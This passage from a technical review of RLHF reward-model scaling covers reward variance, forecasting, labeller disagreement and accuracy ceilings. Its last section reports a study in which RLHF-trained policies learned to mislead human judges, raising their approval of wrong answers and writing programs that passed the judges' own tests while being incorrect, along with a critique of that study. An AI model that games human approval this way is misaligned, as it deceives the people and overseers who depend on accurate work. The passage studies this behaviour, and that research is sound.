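| Squeezed gold model | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
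| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Despite its perfect accuracy, the squeezed model raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first two epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the ordinary reward models raised gold reward faster than training on the gold model itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy.

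These correlations come from very few reward models, and the negative figure is largely due to the squeezed one. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five ordinary models in the same order, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two made some models better than others. The experiment does show that accuracy on other models' answers, which public benchmarks usually measure, can be misleading. The reward model with the highest accuracy on those answers had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own.

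Variance depends on the policy too. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in gold reward. This dependence on the policy may also help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results when the reward model and the policy had different origins.

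The variance of a reward model's scores mainly affects how fast a policy moves, and the model's accuracy mainly affects how much true quality the policy gains along the way. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less divergence from the initial policy. When training continued for long enough, gold reward sometimes fell under the proxies, and it levelled off sooner than under the gold model. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves plot gold reward against distance from the initial policy rather than training steps, so a reward model could have a high peak that a policy would take impractically long to reach. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and with a perfectly accurate reward model it always picks the best answer in the sample.

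| Study | Who judged the policies | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with best-of-n results | Correlation of accuracy with results after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A gold reward model | 10 | 0.75 | 0.64 (PPO) |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly answer keys and programs | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | 0.87 | Low (PPO) |
| Frick and colleagues | Chatbot Arena voters | 9 | – | 0.77 (DPO) |
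| Razin and colleagues | A gold reward model | 6 | – | −0.28 after one epoch (RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO) |

### Forecasting a large policy from a small one

Anthropic's researchers proposed a shortcut in 2022 that doesn't use accuracy. They had trained policies of seven sizes against the same reward model and plotted the reward against d, and the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel. If that holds in general, a developer can train a small policy, measure the starting reward of a large one, and add the two:

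large policy's reward at d = its starting reward + the small policy's gain at d

For example, if a small policy gains 1.5 units by d = 5 and the large policy starts at 0.8, the forecast for the large policy at that distance is 2.3. The researchers offered this as a conjecture, and it forecasts only the reward model's score. Their smaller policies were also unstable, probably because the reward model had learned from a much larger policy's answers, and the researchers had to stop some runs early.

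Later evidence suggests such a forecast would be too high. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. The larger policy must therefore have gained less proxy reward too, so the two lines can't have been parallel.

Hou and colleagues saw the same tendency at much larger sizes. They trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model and tested them on mathematics, coding and difficult science questions. The average gain fell steadily from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. A developer who expected the largest policy to gain as much as the smallest would have overestimated its improvement by a factor of more than two. Part of the decline may come from the tests, since a policy that already answers most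 of the easy questions can improve mainly on the hard ones.

### What a larger training budget buys

Hou and colleagues also varied the reward model's size and the number of answers that the policy writes to each prompt during training. These are the average scores of a 9-billion-parameter policy on five benchmarks, four of them mainly tests of reasoning and one of general knowledge:

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
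|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Going from one answer per prompt to four brought the largest improvement on most tasks. Going from four to 16 added about a point or less with the smaller reward model and 0.1 to 0.3 points with the larger one. The larger reward model with four answers beat the smaller one with 16. Hou and colleagues recommend four to eight answers per prompt as a good use of computing power, followed by a larger reward model. The choice between PPO and GRPO made little difference.

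The pattern didn't carry over to open-ended chat. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language assistants, policies trained against the smaller reward model did better, and training with 16 answers per prompt lowered the score a lot. The researchers suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the human preference labels.

Best-of-n sampling, which uses a reward model to choose the best of several answers, improved reasoning scores much more than PPO did with the same reward models and the same number of answers per prompt. A developer can therefore use a quick best-of-n test to check that a reward model scores good answers above bad ones, but the gain from training will probably be smaller than the gain in the test.

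Longer training was the least effective way to use more compute. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and tested the policy at intervals while training it on them. The training reward rose steadily throughout, but scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then barely moved. A forecast based on the later rise in training reward would have overestimated the improvement in these scores.

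## How do disagreement and error among human judges limit the forecast?

As a reward model nears its accuracy ceiling, each further point of accuracy requires far more comparisons than a fitted line predicts. Random labelling mistakes do little lasting harm to the policy. But permanent disagreement among judges limits how often any one answer can win, and when most judges make the same mistake, training can raise their approval without improving the answers.

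### The price of the next few points

The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted gives a 100-billion-parameter model 72% accuracy at 80,000 comparisons, and adds 1.5 percentage points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. Reaching 76% would therefore take about 14 times as much data, or 1.2 million comparisons. Reaching 80% would take about 17 million, and 100% would take about ten trillion, which is more than a thousand for every person on Earth.

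A curve that levels off at a ceiling c can start from the same point with the same slope:

accuracy = c − h · (D / 80,000)^(−0.015/h)

Here D is the number of comparisons and h = c − 0.72 is the room left below the ceiling. The comparisons needed for each target are then:

| Target accuracy | Straight line | Ceiling of 84% | Ceiling of 80% | Ceiling of 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 300,000 | 340,000 | 370,000 | 440,000 |
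| 76% | 1.2 million | 2.1 million | 3.2 million | 17 million |
| 78% | 4.4 million | 20 million | 130 million | never |
| 80% | 17 million | 520 million | never | never |

The accuracy ceiling set by human disagreement and error increases the number of comparisons needed well before the model reaches it. If the ceiling is 80%, a developer who plans on 4.4 million comparisons to reach 78% accuracy will need 30 times as many.

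Data from far below the ceiling can't show which column applies. Write L for log(D/80,000). Near the starting point, the curve is approximately

0.72 + 0.015L − 0.015²L²/(2h)

The first two terms form the straight line, and only the third depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 80%, the third term is about 0.3 percentage points at 20,000 comparisons, a quarter of the training set. A test set of 5,000 comparisons measures accuracy with a standard error of about 0.65 points. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points at two standard errors would take over 90,000 test comparisons, more than the whole training set.

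In WorldPM, the closest real test of the 17 million figure, Wang and colleagues trained on 15 million forum votes and saw no steady improvement on tests of opinion. Forum votes differ from Anthropic's comparisons, so this result doesn't show where the ceiling is, but it makes extrapolating the line to 80% risky.

### Finding the ceiling with repeated labels

A developer can measure the ceiling by collecting, say, ten labels on each of 1,000 held-out pairs. For each pair, the developer sets one label aside and checks whether the majority of some of the others matches it. Larger votes find the popular answer more reliably, so the match rate climbs toward the ceiling from below. These are the expected rates for two populations whose members agree with each other 73% of the time:

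| Labels in the vote | Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 46% of pairs unanimous, 54% evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 79% | 73% |
| 5 | 82% | 73% |
| 9 | 83% | 73% |
| Ceiling | 84% | 73% |

The winning answer's average share of the ten labels tends to overestimate the ceiling. This estimate would be 84% for the first population and 80% for the second, so the two methods together put the ceiling between 83% and 84% for the first and between 73% and 80% for the second.

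The same labels show whether the reward model can still improve. More data or a larger model could help if it often picks the less popular answer on pairs where nine or ten labellers agree. If nearly all its errors are on close pairs, it is near the ceiling. The 10,000 labels amount to less than 1% of the extra comparisons needed to reach 76% according to the straight line.

Few developers publish even basic statistics on how often their human judges agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which examines safety testing for mental health, cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their methodology sections.

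Asking labellers to check their own earlier choices is a poor substitute for fresh labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Fifteen language models used as judges detected nearly all swaps while their earlier reasoning was still in view, but missed more than half once Wu removed it.

### Why random mistakes do less harm to the policy

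If labellers disagree only because they are careless, a low ceiling on the reward model's accuracy need not limit the policy. A reward model that has learned which answer most labellers choose always scores that answer higher, and a policy trained on it can give everyone the answer they would want.

Measured accuracy also understates progress. If judges split 70 to 30 on every pair and a reward model picks the more popular answer on 90% of pairs, it matches 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, of individual judges' labels. If it then halves its mistakes by picking the more popular answer on 95% of pairs, its measured accuracy rises only to 68%, a gain that is easy to miss.

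Small preferences can also add up. If six answers are ranked by quality and each beats the one below it in 70% of judgements, a reward model's accuracy on neighbouring answers can't exceed 70%. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the five log-odds gaps of 0.85 add up to 4.2, so the top answer would beat the bottom one 98.6% of the time.

In the noisy-label experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, gold reward grew with more data in much the same way as it did with clean labels, even though a perfect copy of the gold model would have matched only about 66% of the noisy labels.

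Stable accuracy can also hide the damage from label errors. Wu corrupted growing shares of the labels used to train reward models of 86 million to 2 billion parameters. The reward signal halved when somewhere between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, while accuracy barely changed. As in the earlier test with 30% of labels reversed, random errors shrink the gaps between scores before they change which answer ranks first. If 90% of labels favour one answer, reversing a random sixth of all the labels cuts the learned score gap from 2.2 to 1.2.

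All of this assumes that mistakes don't favour one kind of answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistent annotators tend to err in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise could reverse some close votes but would hardly move the averages that far. More labels from the same people would reduce the random noise but not the bias.

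### When people permanently disagree

Suppose 60% of people always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% always prefer the longer. A reward model trained on their pooled labels learns to score the short answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by 58, so a policy that began with an even mix ends up writing short answers 98% of the time. It wins just under 60% of judgements against a policy that always writes long answers. Neither style can win more than 60% against the other, and collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of the reward gap more precise without raising that limit.

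A policy that knew each user's taste could do better. It would beat a policy that always writes short answers among the 40% of users who like long ones, and tie with it among the rest. If ties count as half a win, its win rate would be 70%.

Lasting disagreement among judges also makes forecasts too high when they add up score gaps. Suppose the labels compare only short answers with medium ones and medium ones with long ones, and the same 60% of people prefer the shorter answer each time. The reward model learns a score gap of 0.41 for each step, so it predicts that short answers beat long ones 69% of the time, but the true figure is still 60%. Random mistakes on each comparison can produce the same labels, and in that case the 69% could be right.

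Labellers often disagreed in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, but the scores of ordinary reward models barely reflect this. On pairs that most labellers called a tie, one public 27-billion-parameter reward model still gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% where labellers agreed on a winner.

Collecting more anonymous labels won't separate the groups. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how well training on pooled comparisons satisfies users on average. Enough labels recover users' underlying preferences if everyone shares them and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. But when preferences differ, and users aren't identified by group and may each provide only one comparison, there is no way to sort them into groups and estimate a reward for each.

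The answer that wins most of the pooled labels can have the lower average reward. Say 60% of users prefer the short answer by 2 units of reward and 40% prefer the long one by 4. The long answer has the higher average reward, because 0.4 × 4 is more than 0.6 × 2. But the first group chooses the short answer 88% of the time and the second group chooses it 2% of the time, so about 54% of pooled labels favour the short one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result by Shirali and colleagues that, under some conditions, the best single policy maximises average reward across types of user. Finding that policy may require knowing each annotator's type, which datasets often don't record.

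One response to disagreement is to train a separate reward model for each segment of the population. Individual users provide too few comparisons to train a model for each person, so some methods treat each user as a mixture of a few shared reward components and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Such a model could exceed the ceiling for pooled labels, but a developer would have to measure its gains separately.

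### Checking the reward model's forecast against people

Bai and colleagues' reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the trained policy, largely because it had scored different conversations from the ones they held. An experiment in which a gold model scores single answers to fixed prompts would miss this. To break the gap down, Bai and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for snapshots of their policy in four ways:

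| How they calculated the rating | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores on held-out prompts | – |
| Reward model's average score on the crowdworkers' conversations | The conversations |
| Reward model's choice of winner in those conversations | Scores become choices |
| Crowdworkers' own choices | The judge |

The paper shows the size of the gap only in a plot and gives no figure for the share due to the conversations. Replacing scores with choices made little difference, which suggests that the size of the scores was not the main problem. The rest of the gap is disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same answers.

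On a set of comparisons written by researchers, the reward models' confident mistakes were all on choices between an honest but unhelpful answer and a well-written one with subtle errors. The worst was on a question about how the US president is elected. The reward models strongly preferred an answer that cited a supposed Google search and gave the number of electors as 270, when there are 538. The better answer was an admission of ignorance. A second reward model trained on similar data could easily make the same mistake, and so could a gold model.

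The WebGPT study found a more encouraging result for best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter validation reward model on comparisons separate from those used to train the model being optimised. Its predictions matched people's preferences well for best-of-n with up to 64 samples, but the researchers did not trust it after reinforcement learning. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting policy's 68% of the time (a gain of about 131 Elo points), but preferred the answers from reinforcement learning only 58% of the time (about 56 points).

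One likely reason is that most of the reward model's training data came from the starting policy and from best-of-n, which may have made it more reliable on those answers. The test also covers little optimisation, since best-of-64 moves the policy only about 3.2 nats. Best-of-n also benefited in this task because each extra attempt could visit different websites, and the reward model could compare what each one found.

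The starting policy also affects the measured gain. Nakano and colleagues found that adjusting the sampling temperature and the length of the first training stage closed much of the gap they had seen between the starting policy and reinforcement learning. A forecast calibrated against a poorly tuned baseline would therefore overestimate the gain.

### Approval without correctness

People can also be wrong about which answers are good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. One 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and another of the same size wrote programs. The researchers optimised the policies with PPO and had 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judge whether the results were correct. The readers had three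 minutes per question and the programmers ten.

For the questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on earlier human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Setup | Change in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
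|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setup. The programmers spent slightly longer judging programs from the optimised policy, so the judges hadn't become lazier. Those programs were harder to read and often passed all the judges' own tests despite being wrong. The simple programming reward correlated at 0.59 with the students' verdicts, which correlated at 0.63 with each other. A reward can therefore predict one person's verdicts almost as well as another person's verdicts do and still be a poor guide to correctness.

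Adding judges would not necessarily have helped, because a majority vote makes an error more likely when each judge is more likely than not to make it. Individual judges approved 47% of wrong answers before training with the Chatbot Arena reward and 70% after. If every wrong answer had the same chance of approval and judges decided independently, a majority of three would have approved 45% before training and 79% after.

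A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on what caused the result. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The policy saw only the opening, and in about 87% of cases GPT-4o judged that the opening didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, training could mainly reward arguments that sounded convincing. When they reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

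Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They also added written reasoning before each answer and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as proxy reward increased. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the gain depended on the story. The other changes alone were enough to stop accuracy from falling during training.

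The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges can't check long documents either. This is true of some labelling work, but the paper had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and hadn't mentioned these limits. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in normal training.

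The programming result is less affected, although about a third of the prompts were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task or repeat the human study, so the original measurements of the judges' mistakes still stand. Nobody has yet shown how often people would make such mistakes if the policy and the reward model both had the information they needed during training.
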